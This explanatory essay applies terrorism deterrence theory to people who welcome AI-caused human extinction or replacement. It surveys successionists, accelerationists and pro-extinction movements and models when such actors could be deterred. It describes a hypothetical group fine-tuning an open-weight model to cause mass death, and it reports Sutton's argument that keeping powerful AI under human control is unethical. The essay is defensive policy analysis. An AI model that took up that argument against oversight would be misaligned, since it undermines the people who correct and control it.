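# Can people who welcome an AI catastrophe or human replacement be deterred?

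## What deterrence is and what it needs

Deterrence means getting someone not to do something by changing what they expect to lose or achieve by doing it, while offering them something better if they refrain. Governments use armies to deter invasions and prison sentences to deter burglaries. Both rely on the other side having something it would hate to lose, such as a war or a few years of freedom.

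Human extinction is the gravest loss that people warn artificial intelligence could cause. Some researchers think that an AI system far more capable than people could end up killing everyone, and *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) describes a flurry of such predictions from industry insiders in September 2026. A warning about extinction will not deter a developer who wants it to happen.

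That exchange is invented, and the nearest real statements are milder. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for success), once asked people to imagine that AIs take over and "kill us all", and then asked whether it was so bad that humans are not the last form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, quote the remark to argue against it. Sutton was accepting an outcome and did not propose harming anyone. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of the industry, claims to have met many AI workers who believe "it would be good to wipe out people", according to Torres (2025) in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. This is one critic's account of private talk, and Lanier has also said that the believers are few, though influential, according to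 Landymore in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

Developers who see the danger and keep building usually give other reasons. The most common, Wright reports, is that an adversary will build it first if they don't. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a large AI lab who expects AI to rule over people permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome" and said his greatest fear is that everyone might die. Someone trying to restrain these developers could appeal to their concerns, since a developer worried about a rival might slow down if the rival did too, and the employee already dreads the catastrophe. The invented developer does not fear the catastrophe and would not slow down because a rival did.

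### The threat and the offer

In *Deterring Terrorism* (2005), the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva argue that deterrence can work against many terrorists. Their definition of a deterrence strategy covers private groups as well as states, so it carries over to AI. The definition has two elements. The first is a threat or action that makes the adversary expect to lose more from some behavior. The second is an offer, spoken or implied, of a different state of affairs if the adversary refrains.

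The offer is easy to overlook. Trager and Zagorcheva give a Cold War example in which more nuclear weapons may make a country less safe from a first strike. The extra weapons may give the country more reason to strike first, so its promise "we will leave you alone if you leave us alone" becomes harder to believe. Its adversary may then decide to strike before it is too late. If deterrence depended only on the threat, the extra weapons could do no harm.

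Deterrence therefore requires some outcome that both enemies prefer to a fight. In a passage reprinted by the Stimson Center, Thomas Schelling, the economist whose 1960s work shaped the theory, wrote that there must be some common interest, "if only in the avoidance of mutual damage". If two sides rank every outcome in exactly reverse order, there is nothing both prefer to a fight.

Trager and Zagorcheva add the requirement that the deterrer must be the one who imposes the cost, at least in some circumstances. Telling the invented developer "your system will kill you too" doesn't meet this requirement, because the system would do the killing. That statement is a warning, and whether it works depends on what the developer already fears. A threat of prison, however, adds a new cost, and a person who is untroubled by extinction may still dislike prison.

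### Punishment, denial, prevention and persuasion

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, the *model weights*. Training adjusts these weights, and anyone with a copy of them and the means to run it has, in effect, the model. Training takes *compute*, or processing power, which comes from specialized chips running for weeks or months, usually in data centers. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time, and few organizations can afford the compute to train one. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so others can download it, run it and train it further. This further training can take far less compute than building a model from scratch, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

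Suppose ten people want an AI system that would help them kill on an enormous scale. They cannot train a frontier model, so they plan to download an open-weight model and modify it on chips rented from a cloud company.

Deterrence by punishment threatens something the group values. For example, the government might announce long prison terms for anyone who modifies a model for such a purpose. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that punishment can follow a step toward an attack as well as the attack itself. For this group, the threat has to apply to an earlier step, such as renting the chips or first trying to modify the model, because no court would be left to sentence anyone if the plan fully succeeded.

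Deterrence by denial persuades the group that the attempt will fail or will not be worth the effort. Suppose the cloud company checks its customers and looks for suspicious training runs. The members learn of this, conclude that they would never finish, and drop the plan. According to a RAND study that Trager and Zagorcheva quote, punishment works through fear, while "denial depends on causing hopelessness". Denial therefore depends on how the group sees the attempt. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, published in per Concordiam, likewise describes denial as making an attack *appear* unlikely to succeed, and adds that defeating a real attack can have the same effect if the attacker then gives up.

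Prevention makes the act impossible or stops it midway, whatever the group believes. If the company cuts off the members' access halfway through, they still want to carry on and would if they could. Schelling makes the same distinction between brute force and coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. Force will "work against weeds or floods as well as against armies", but coercion needs a victim who can suffer or has something to lose. The victim must also see the harm coming and be able to avoid it by giving way.

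Persuasion changes what the group wants or believes without imposing any penalty. A former member might convince the others that the world they hope for would be worthless even by their own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument to people who would welcome an AI successor, saying that a superintelligence built in haste might well not be conscious and would probably leave behind a universe with no flourishing minds.

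One measure can serve several of these purposes. The cloud company's checks count as denial if the group hears of them and gives up, and as prevention if the group tries and gets caught. This makes the record hard to interpret, because a thwarted attempt leaves arrests and seized machines, while a plan that ten people quietly dropped may leave no trace. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, also warns against counting every action against a group as deterrence. He argues that actions taken to defeat a group are not deterrence, even when the same government is also deterring that group from seeking weapons of mass destruction.

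Sin also distinguishes between deterring terrorism as a tactic and deterring it as a strategy. A group deterred tactically gives up a particular kind of activity, while a group deterred strategically stops relying on terrorism to reach its goals, or never starts. The government's measures may look identical to an outsider in both cases. In the AI group's case, the cloud company's checks might end the plan to rent chips but leave the members looking for another way to kill, which would be a real but limited gain.

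### The conditions for success

Both punishment and denial require that the group understand the threat. In *How Much for the Pen*, a War Room podcast transcript, a teacher at the U.S. Army War College says he cannot deter people who do not know what he is trying to deter. The ten members would learn where the line was from a rule that named the modifications it covered and the penalty for making them, but very little from a general declaration against "dangerous AI." *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, notes that Schelling treated coercive conflict as a violent form of communication, but that few officers see killing and dying that way.

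Costs and benefits must also influence the group's decision, and the costs that matter are the ones its members perceive. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, distinguishes crime studies that compare whole populations, for example to see whether states with a death penalty have less crime, from studies of individuals, which test whether people who see a higher risk of being arrested and punished themselves commit fewer crimes. Only the studies of individuals test the reasoning that deterrence assumes. If the members of the AI group believe that nobody enforces the law on modifying models, a harsher sentence will do little to deter them.

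Trager and Zagorcheva describe the decision as a comparison that people make at each stage of a plot. A person stops when the risk of detection and punishment outweighs the benefit of success multiplied by its probability. In symbols, let *B* be the value the person places on success and *p* the chance of achieving it. Let *C* be the cost of punishment and *q* the chance of suffering it. The person stops when

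*qC* > *pB*.

Punishment works by raising *qC*, and denial mainly by lowering *p*. If the offer for refraining is worth *R* to the person, they refrain when *R* + *qC* > *pB*, so a good enough offer can make up for a weak threat.

Punishment also requires that the government be able to reach something the group values more than what it expects to gain by acting. The threat must be credible too. Trager and Zagorcheva take this to mean that the government can carry it out and has a reason to, because doing so would leave it no worse off in the long run than doing nothing, even if it requires sacrifices in the short run. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, puts more weight on belief. He argues that how badly a threat would hurt the person making it need not matter much if the other side believes it. For example, shutting down a large data center on discovering a plot like this one would hurt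 many innocent customers, but the threat could still work if the group, or the data center's owner, thought the government meant it.

A deterrent aimed at an act works only if people who do not commit the act can expect to be left alone. This offer must be credible, like the threat, and governments can easily undermine it. Suppose the police start arresting people merely for saying that humanity should give way to machines. Members of the group who hold that opinion then face arrest whether or not they modify a model, so the threat against modifying one loses most of its effect.

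### Three reasons for doubting deterrence

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many officials and scholars concluded that fanatics could not be deterred. The U.S. National Security Strategy of 2002 said that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". Over the next two decades, scholars extended deterrence theory from armies to the financing, recruitment and public standing of violent groups. Sin reviews that research and finds that it answers the objection that deterrence is the wrong framework, provided those who use it are precise about whom they want to influence and how.

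Trager and Zagorcheva describe three doubts about deterring terrorists. The weakest is that terrorists are irrational and do not weigh gains against losses. Terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose methods that serve them, even if some individual members do not. Trager and Zagorcheva also quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that deterrence needs "much less than full rationality". The AI group could likewise hold a belief that nearly everyone finds monstrous and still weigh gains against losses when deciding how to act on it.

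Another doubt about deterrence is that terrorists have no "return address", a place to retaliate against. How far this applies in AI depends on the project. A company training a frontier model is easy to find because it has offices and investors and uses a lot of electricity, but a few people modifying an open-weight model on their own machines may be extremely hard to find. That is a serious obstacle to deterring them, though better detection would reduce it whatever they believed.

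The invented developer raises the remaining doubt, which is about motivation. Trager and Zagorcheva define motivation as the extent to which people value their political goals over other things, including life, liberty, property and social standing. They consider it the most serious difficulty for deterrence, and the comparison above shows why. If an attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success and an even chance of being punished, and the punishment would take away 100 units of whatever the person values, the expected loss is 50. Someone who values success at 1,000 expects to gain only 10 by trying and is deterred, but someone who values it at a million expects to gain 10,000 and goes ahead. Making punishment certain would raise the expected loss only to 100. To stop this person by denial alone, with the threat unchanged, a government would have to push the chance of success below 1 in 20,000.

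The numbers are made up, but the difficulty is general. Trager and Zagorcheva respond by looking for something else to threaten, rather than proposing ever harsher sentences. A militant who is ready to die usually wants something to outlive him, often a local cause such as a separate homeland. A powerful state can help or hinder that cause, so he may hold back for its sake even when prison and death would not stop him. A developer who hopes that AI will replace humans may also have a cause that someone could set back. It is much less clear what a person who wants everyone dead would be afraid to lose.

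## Who welcomes an AI catastrophe or the replacement of humanity

Accepting that humans might one day die out is very different from wanting to kill them. Many people who welcome an AI successor hope it will carry on something they love about humanity, and some expect to become part of it. Others mostly want the technology to advance faster. A much smaller number want all life to end because of the suffering in it, and a few people have tried to cause mass death. The table gives the usual form of each position, though individuals' views vary.

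| Position | What its holders want | Human death | Violence | What else they value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successionism | AI that inherits the future from us | A price that some accept; others leave it open | Not part of the view | Intelligence, consciousness, the quality of the successor |
| Merging and uploading | To become more than human, through implants or by copying minds into computers | Not the aim, though critics expect it for those left behind | Not part of the view | Their own survival |
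| Technological accelerationism | AI development at top speed | Usually not implied | Not part of the view | Growth and discovery |
| Handoverism | A trustworthy AI in charge, with humans alive | A disaster to avoid | Not part of the view | Human welfare, research on AI safety |
| Pro-extinction views based on suffering | An end to suffering through an end to sentient life | The aim | Not required by the view, but it has had violent followers | Relief from pain |
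| Apocalyptic or nihilist violence | To destroy a corrupt world or take revenge on it | The aim or the means | Yes | Often a reborn world and a place in it |

### Heirs to humanity

In a passage quoted in Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form", and said this was why he was less alarmed than many others. Parents usually die before their children without being killed, and Moravec's comparison suggests that humanity could give way to its machines in a similar way.

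Sutton argued in more detail, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that succession to AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no single authority and no agreed view of how to run the world. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

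These four steps predict an outcome but don't show that it would be good, and Sutton acknowledged that some versions of it would be bad. Separately, he welcomes succession because he thinks humanity's record is poor and because he sees designed minds as the latest stage in a history of the universe that began with dust and stars. According to Landymore, he also told the Wall Street Journal that it would be "OK" for humans to lose their place if we really were holding the universe back.

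Patel accepted all four steps but was still worried. He pointed out that future humans could turn out to be Nazis, and that people would not be comfortable handing them power just because they were human. He wanted developers to give AI good values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. He then said it was very important that change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". A secret plan to kill everyone would plainly break that condition, and building a successor that most people had never agreed to arguably would too.

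Sutton also opposes keeping powerful AI under tight human control. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that treating such systems as slaves would be unethical. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he says people should embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Believing that succession is inevitable would affect how someone weighs a threat or an offer. If AI will take over whatever one developer does, that developer achieves little by holding back, but also little by risking prison to make it happen sooner.

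Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build what he calls a "worthy successor". In TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines it as an entity that is more capable, more intelligent and better at surviving than all of humanity, and that "subsequently" has more moral value. This suggests that moral value follows from capability, which is a large assumption. He gave more weight to consciousness in a New York speech described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further.

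In *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, Tangermann quotes Faggella describing his group as advocating "the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", so that it goes in the right direction. Someone who holds this view has a reason to fear an AI catastrophe caused by carelessness, since it could wipe out humanity without leaving a worthy successor.

In *Martin Rees*, an episode of his interview series, Faggella describes the British cosmologist as believing that humanity is a stepping stone to a new, designed form of intelligence. In the episode's subtitle, humans step aside *if* the AIs are conscious, so an unconscious AI that killed everyone would not count as a successor by that standard.

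The evidence that Google co-founder Larry Page is a successionist is secondhand. Landymore reports that MIT professor Max Tegmark recalled Page calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015. Vox reports that Page also accused Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a takeover by digital minds.

Faggella gave the speech at an invitation-only Worthy Successor symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him.

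The guests disagreed on how much of humanity should survive. A biologist told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company was "okay with" nobody surviving "on the cosmic level", because he thought the human spirit would live on in AI systems, which learn from human writing.

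### Speed, merger and handover

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the part of technological accelerationism closest to successionism. Its founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos. In a text that Kulveit quotes, he argues that the universe favors matter that gets better at capturing energy and using it up. Life arose through this process, and e/acc aims to speed it up. Verdon has also written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to Vox. If machines were better than humans at capturing energy, his principle would favor the machines. However, it is hard to see why a tendency in physics would give anyone a reason to want what it leads to.

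Many people want AI to develop quickly but don't want it to replace humans. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he wrote in his manifesto that humans "will always be the masters of technology". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", a boast about speed that doesn't show that he wants AI to replace humans.

Some technologists hope to outlive ordinary humanity by changing themselves. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for a long time before answering "Yes". According to Torres, Thiel then said that he wanted people to transform their minds and whole bodies, but that he would rather keep his body than have a computer program simulate him. People with such hopes would lose a great deal if an AI killed everyone.

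Handoverists want humans to survive under an AI that runs the world. Teslo thinks the blogger Scott Alexander favors a version in which people build a godlike AI, conclude that it is "fully aligned", meaning that it has the right goals, and then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. *AI 2040*, a proposal by members of the AI safety community, ends with a similar transfer of power. Alexander, who helped lay out its "Plan A", says that scientists should first get the time and resources to solve alignment. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) quotes an open letter in which he wrote that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

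Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. Handoverists can accept her first objection without changing their values. They want people to live well, so evidence that an AI was dangerous would give them a reason to wait.

### An end to suffering

Efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, is the view that sentient life should end because of the suffering it involves. Promortalism is the related view that it is better to die than to go on living. Neither view gives AI a special role, and an efilist could strongly object to an AI successor, including the kind Faggella hopes for. If the machines were conscious, they might suffer too, perhaps in enormous numbers.

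The philosophical root of these views is negative utilitarianism, which puts reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that it seemed to recommend a "benevolent world-exploder" who would kill everybody to spare them further pain. In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Kallenborn and Ackerman treated a strong form of the doctrine as a possible motive for terrorism but knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted it. In 2025, a man with pro-extinction beliefs bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, with a conventional explosive.

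Other people want humanity gone for the sake of nature. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement thinks the planet would be better off without us, but Torres (2016) points out in *Agential Risks* that it rejects violence and coercion. The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front calls humanity a "virus" that must be expunged from the Earth, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman. Both groups want humanity gone, but police would have reason to worry only about the Gaia Liberation Front.

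### The argument over the word "successionism"

On October 5, 2026, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. The writer Ginevra Davis uses the same image in her essay "The Silicon Man", writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Teslo reads Davis as treating human extinction as a cosmic calling.

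Many readers thought Musk meant something similar. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called him "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI thought he was claiming that people are building a successor species. Teslo, more cautiously, says that Musk seems to have made peace with the possibility. That would be quite a change, since she traces his early interest in AI to his opposition to Page's successionism. But Musk did not say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards. The metaphor also leaves this open, because a real bootloader stays on the machine after the main system starts.

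Émile Torres, a longtime critic of these ideas, thinks the word "successionism" is too narrow. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, describes a pro-extinction outlook in which the first step is to create or become a new posthuman species and the second is to replace humanity with it. People who accept both steps hold what Torres calls the replacement view, and people who accept only the first hold the coexistence view. AI successionists want to build separate machines that displace us. Others want to become the posthumans themselves and strongly object to being displaced, and Torres worries that people who use the narrow word will overlook this second group.

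Torres also argues that coexistence would not last, because posthumans with far greater abilities would have no use for biological humans, who would keep consuming resources. In Torres's view, humanity would therefore die out whatever the founders had intended. The people Torres discusses include Altman, who thinks that we will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that uploaded minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

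The prediction may be right, but people can bring about an extinction they dread. Torres counts Eliezer Yudkowsky among the pro-extinctionists, partly because Yudkowsky once wondered aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Yet Yudkowsky is one of Sutton's critics and dreads a hastily built superintelligence. The broad label is useful for asking where a project might lead, but much less useful for working out what would stop the people behind it, because the people given that label fear very different things. Torres advocates nothing "beyond debate and persuasion" to stop them.

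### How common the views are

Nobody quoted here has counted the people who hold these views. Vox says successionism "is not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential, but much of its reporting comes from an event for people interested in the idea. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote that successionism did not seem popular or common, though she had overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced us. She found handoverism "alarmingly common", even among people devoted to humanity's survival. Torres wrote in 2025 that the wish for separate AI successors had become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley, which seems to conflict with Lanier's impression that there are few believers.

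Observers may disagree partly because they know different people. An opinion could be familiar at a few AI companies and almost unknown elsewhere. Torres claims that virtually none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over. That is probably close to the truth, but it too is an assertion rather than a poll result.

Kulveit gives a reason to expect successionism to be more common inside the AI industry. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Successionism lets them do both by treating the disaster as an achievement. People closest to the most advanced systems should therefore feel the most pressure to believe it. A commenter on the essay objected that someone could write much the same thing about belief in AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychologize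 opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit has not tested the explanation, so it adds little to the evidence on how many people are successionists. If it is right, though, many successionists still have an ordinary conscience and adopted the view to ease it.

### How many would act

In 2016 Torres proposed a thought experiment for identifying people who might destroy the world, in which everyone on Earth has access to a "doomsday button". Anyone who would press it to cause human extinction must be willing to die and must want everyone else to die too. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want themselves or their people to survive. It also rules out many religious killers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected its own members to survive the coming war. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate group who killed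 themselves in 1997 killed no one else. Torres knew of no notable group that had combined suicide with killing everyone else.

Most successionists would have no reason to press that button today, because it would kill the people who build AI and run the power grid, leaving no successor. They would have a reason only if the button also produced a successor, and Faggella would presumably want to know whether it was a worthy one. The test also requires no effort, and many people who might press a button in a moment of despair would never spend years acquiring a weapon.

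Mass killers may also have aims other than extinction. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, lists three: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, and setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war. A killer's aim limits the choice of weapon. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the radical environmental group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small, enlightened band of revolutionaries. It therefore needed a planet that could still support life. An uncontrollable AI would have been a poor choice for RISE because it might have killed the revolutionaries too and made the planet uninhabitable.

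Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's roughly eight billion people want to exterminate humanity, because of mental illness, personal trauma or private beliefs. A person acting alone would find this much harder than a group would, but the members of a group usually need to share the motive. If one person in ten million had the wish, there would be about 800 such people scattered across the world, and most would never have met another. An ideology could bring them together, but few ideologies call for everyone's death.

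They identify three that might: negative utilitarianism, extreme environmentalism, and what they call "cathartic utopianism", the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin. Most cathartic utopians are no threat, because they are content to prepare and wait for God or another outside force to destroy the world. The danger comes from the minority who believe they must start the destruction themselves.

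Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to end humanity in the near to medium term. They discuss artificial superintelligence as a possible weapon. If building it takes an enormous data center, terrorists would struggle to get one, but a radicalized computer scientist who already had access might not. If a laptop and a cloud account were enough, far more people could try. Kallenborn and Ackerman warned in 2023 that advances in AI could lower the barriers considerably, so their estimate of the danger may become outdated, though their account of motives depends much less on the technology.

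Vox, Teslo and Torres describe successionists who write essays, give talks and go to parties. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", is the best-known killer with a theory about technology, but he opposed it. He killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995, and wanted to bring down industrial civilization. More recently, prosecutors have charged members of a small group known as the Zizians over several killings, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in January 2025. The group came out of Bay Area circles that feared an AI catastrophe, although that fear does not clearly explain the killings. Neither case involved anyone known to want AI to replace humanity.

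## The argument that such people cannot be deterred

President George W. Bush said in a 2006 speech that terrorists "cannot be deterred" but would be defeated (quoted in Wilner 2008, *Global Counterterrorism*). The political scientist Robert Pape gave the reasoning when he wrote that many terrorists are "willing to die, and so not deterred by fear of punishment" (quoted in Trager and Zagorcheva).

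The reasoning seems even stronger for a developer who wants an AI system to kill everyone. It goes like this:

1. A threat deters people only if it endangers something they value more than what they expect to gain by acting.
2. This developer values the catastrophe above everything else.
3. The catastrophe therefore outweighs anything others could threaten, and a threat of more destruction is welcome.

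If all of this is right, governments can stop the developer only by force.

### Testing the premises

The argument is right that the threat of punishment cannot deter such people. But what they expect to gain from an attempt depends on its chance of success as well as on how much they want the outcome, so even someone who desperately wants a catastrophe may expect little from a particular attempt.

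A defender of the argument can reply that a large enough prize makes up for poor odds, and that no chance would be too small for someone who valued the catastrophe without limit. The reply is good if the person would lose only things they hardly care about, such as years of freedom to a prison sentence. It is much weaker if the attempt uses up something the person needs for the same goal. For example, a group that can expect only one try has a reason to save it for a better moment.

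*Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a RAND study of al-Qaeda, found that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risks. A recruit may be willing to die but still prefer to die in a spectacular success than in a failed mission. This evidence comes from groups that planned to keep fighting after each attack, so it may not apply to someone planning a single act meant to end humanity.

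Very few people fit the description of the developer. Most people who welcome an AI successor also care what it would be like, and most violent groups want something to survive. A defender of the argument can reply that it concerns only people who do fit, and that one such person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. That is fair, but the argument then applies to far fewer people than it is usually used to describe.

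Outsiders also find it hard to tell who fits this description. Wilner quotes Hussein Mussawi, a founder of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, as saying "We are fighting to wipe out the enemy" and not to win recognition or offers. Yet in 1996 Hezbollah agreed to stop attacking targets inside Israel, and almost a decade later Trager and Zagorcheva considered the agreement generally successful. An official who had taken Mussawi at his word would not have tried to negotiate the agreement.

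The argument's biggest mistake is to infer from the developer's values that every threat is useless. A developer who values the catastrophe above everything else must also care a great deal about how likely it is, so a threat to make it less likely is a threat to what they value most. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that highly motivated terrorists are reluctant to run even small risks to their political goals, so their devotion makes this kind of threat stronger. The ten people who planned to modify an open-weight model might not mind prison, but they might still be deterred by the prospect of a failed attempt in which they lost their machines and alerted every cloud company to their method.

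The skeptic's best reply is that the authorities would do all this anyway. A group gains nothing by holding back if it will suffer the same losses whatever it does. Schelling wrote that the prospect of certain death may stun an adversary, "but it gives him no choice". Davis and Jenkins point out that the United States had no deal to offer al-Qaeda, because it was trying to eradicate the organization. Wilner asks whether al-Qaeda's leaders could have believed that American and allied forces would stop hunting them if they stopped attacking.

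This reply correctly identifies the offer as the difficulty. Governments have many ways to hurt a group that wants human extinction, but they can hardly promise to leave its project alone.

But governments do not do everything they could to everyone they fear. Police have limited time, courts demand evidence, and many countries do not imprison people for their opinions. A group that has broken no law keeps some freedom it would lose after a failed attempt. Trager and Zagorcheva say that threats of force are most productive when force is moderately effective, so that a state could disrupt a group but not easily destroy it. In that case, the state can offer not to spend its limited resources on people who have done nothing.

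### When preferences are exactly opposed

To explain why the offer matters so much, Schelling imagined two sides with nothing in common. "If his pain were our greatest delight and our satisfaction his greatest woe", he wrote, each side would just hurt and frustrate the other.

Suppose two outcomes differ only in the chance of human extinction, which is 20 percent in one and 30 percent in the other. The government prefers the lower risk and the developer prefers the higher one. Any agreement to move from one outcome to the other would make one side worse off, so that side will refuse it. The same is true with more outcomes if the two sides rank them in reverse order.

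In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) called complete opposition of interests a special case that would arise in a war of extermination and "otherwise not even in war". In a preface to a later edition, he recalled the book's effect on John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a British defense minister. Strachey had known that enemies could share some interests, but he had assumed that these were separate from the conflict. The book persuaded him that they could be part of it.

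Two sides can hate each other without having completely opposed interests. For Schelling, winning means gaining by one's own values, which does not require doing better than the enemy. A militant who hates a government but wants a homeland may gain from a deal with it. R. N. Smart's "benevolent world-exploder", who would kill out of pity, might hate nobody and still have nothing to bargain over.

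Even then, a government may share some aims with a person who wants extinction in order to end suffering. Both would prefer that people who stay alive be free from pain. But this shared preference helps with deterrence only if the person would give up some chance of extinction to satisfy it. Someone who always puts extinction first might welcome better treatment of the sick without changing their plans.

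### Motivation and overlap

Trager and Zagorcheva sort terrorists by how strongly they are motivated and by whether the deterring state could at least partly accommodate some of their goals. This gives four groups, each with its own strategies.

| Motivation | The state could accommodate some goals | The state could accommodate none |
|---|---|---|
| Lower: personal goods matter more than the cause | Threaten personal goods and political goals; deterrence by denial | Threaten personal goods; deterrence by denial |
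| Higher: the cause matters more than life | Threaten political goals; temporary deterrence; deterrence by denial | Temporary deterrence; deterrence by denial |

Both axes are matters of degree. A financier may support a violent cause but also enjoy a comfortable life, and so fear losing property. If a group is ready to die for a homeland, the state can offer to stay out of the local conflict and threaten to intervene if the group helps more dangerous allies.

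Trager and Zagorcheva write that highly motivated terrorists whose goals leave no room for accommodation "cannot be deterred, though they can be influenced". They think that few groups fit this description, and that from the American point of view only parts of the al-Qaeda network did. Davis and Jenkins describe a similar type, driven by action or religious commitment, whose demands are "insatiable". These terrorists change their objectives whenever they need a reason to continue, so a concession would satisfy them only briefly. Davis and Jenkins conclude that governments must typically eradicate, deflect or isolate them.

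The table lists two kinds of deterrence even for people who cannot be deterred, because Trager and Zagorcheva mean only that no threat will make these people give up their aim. A threat may still make them postpone an attack, and strong defences may make them choose a different target. For this reason Davis and Jenkins prefer the term "influence", which includes persuasion, positive inducements, raising the risks of an operation, and defeating one group to discourage others.

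The scheme also separates people who may sound alike when they talk about the end of humanity. Handoverists have much in common with any government that fears a catastrophe. A successionist who hoped for a conscious successor would have less in common with it, but the government could still allow careful research and threaten to restrict it if a reckless project went ahead. Only a person who wanted everyone dead, cared little about personal loss and had no other aim worth compromising for would clearly belong in the bottom right of the table.

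### Temporary deterrence

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that if a state has even a chance of retaliating effectively, a highly motivated group may hold back until it has built the capability for a larger strike. They call this temporary deterrence. Aum Shinrikyo's pause in 1990, before it resumed work on weapons, may be an example.

Officials could mistake the pause for success. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that this pattern may help explain why terrorists carried out fewer attacks in the 1990s but killed more people in each one. A change in the groups or their beliefs could produce the same trend without any deterrence, so the figures alone are not enough to confirm this explanation. The longer a group prepares, the more likely someone is to discover it, which limits how long it can safely wait.

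A pause is useful if the state uses it to find and disrupt the group. For AI, the value of a year's delay depends on what else changes during that year. Investigators may find the group, and cloud companies may get better at spotting suspicious training runs. But by the end of the year, the group may also be able to download a much more capable model.

### A simple model of waiting

An actor who cares about only one cause, such as human extinction, and not at all about personal loss can choose between acting now and waiting by comparing their own estimates of three probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt now succeeds. Let *f* be the chance that the cause wins anyway after a failed attempt, perhaps because other people carry it on. Let *w* be the chance that the cause wins if the actor waits, which includes the chance that a later, better attempt succeeds.

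An attempt succeeds outright with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the cause then still has a chance *f*. The total chance of winning after an attempt is therefore *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and the actor goes ahead when

*p* + (1 − *p*)*f* > *w*.

Suppose an attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success (*p* = 0.01) and the cause has a 30 percent chance of success if the actor waits (*w* = 0.30). If a failed attempt would leave the cause with a 25 percent chance, its total chance with an attempt is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2575, which is less than 0.30, so the actor waits. If a failed attempt would leave it with a 29.5 percent chance, the total is about 0.302, so the actor makes the attempt.

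The actor switches from one choice to the other when *f* = (*w* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), which is about 0.293 here. A government could therefore deter this actor by convincing it that a failure would cut the cause's chances from 30 percent to below 29.3 percent, a drop of only about 0.7 percentage points.

The strength of the actor's devotion does not appear in the formula. Valuing the cause a million times more would multiply both sides of the comparison equally and leave the decision unchanged. The original argument is therefore wrong about devotion. Great devotion can outweigh a threat of prison but not a threat to the cause, because the more the actor values the cause, the greater that loss would be.

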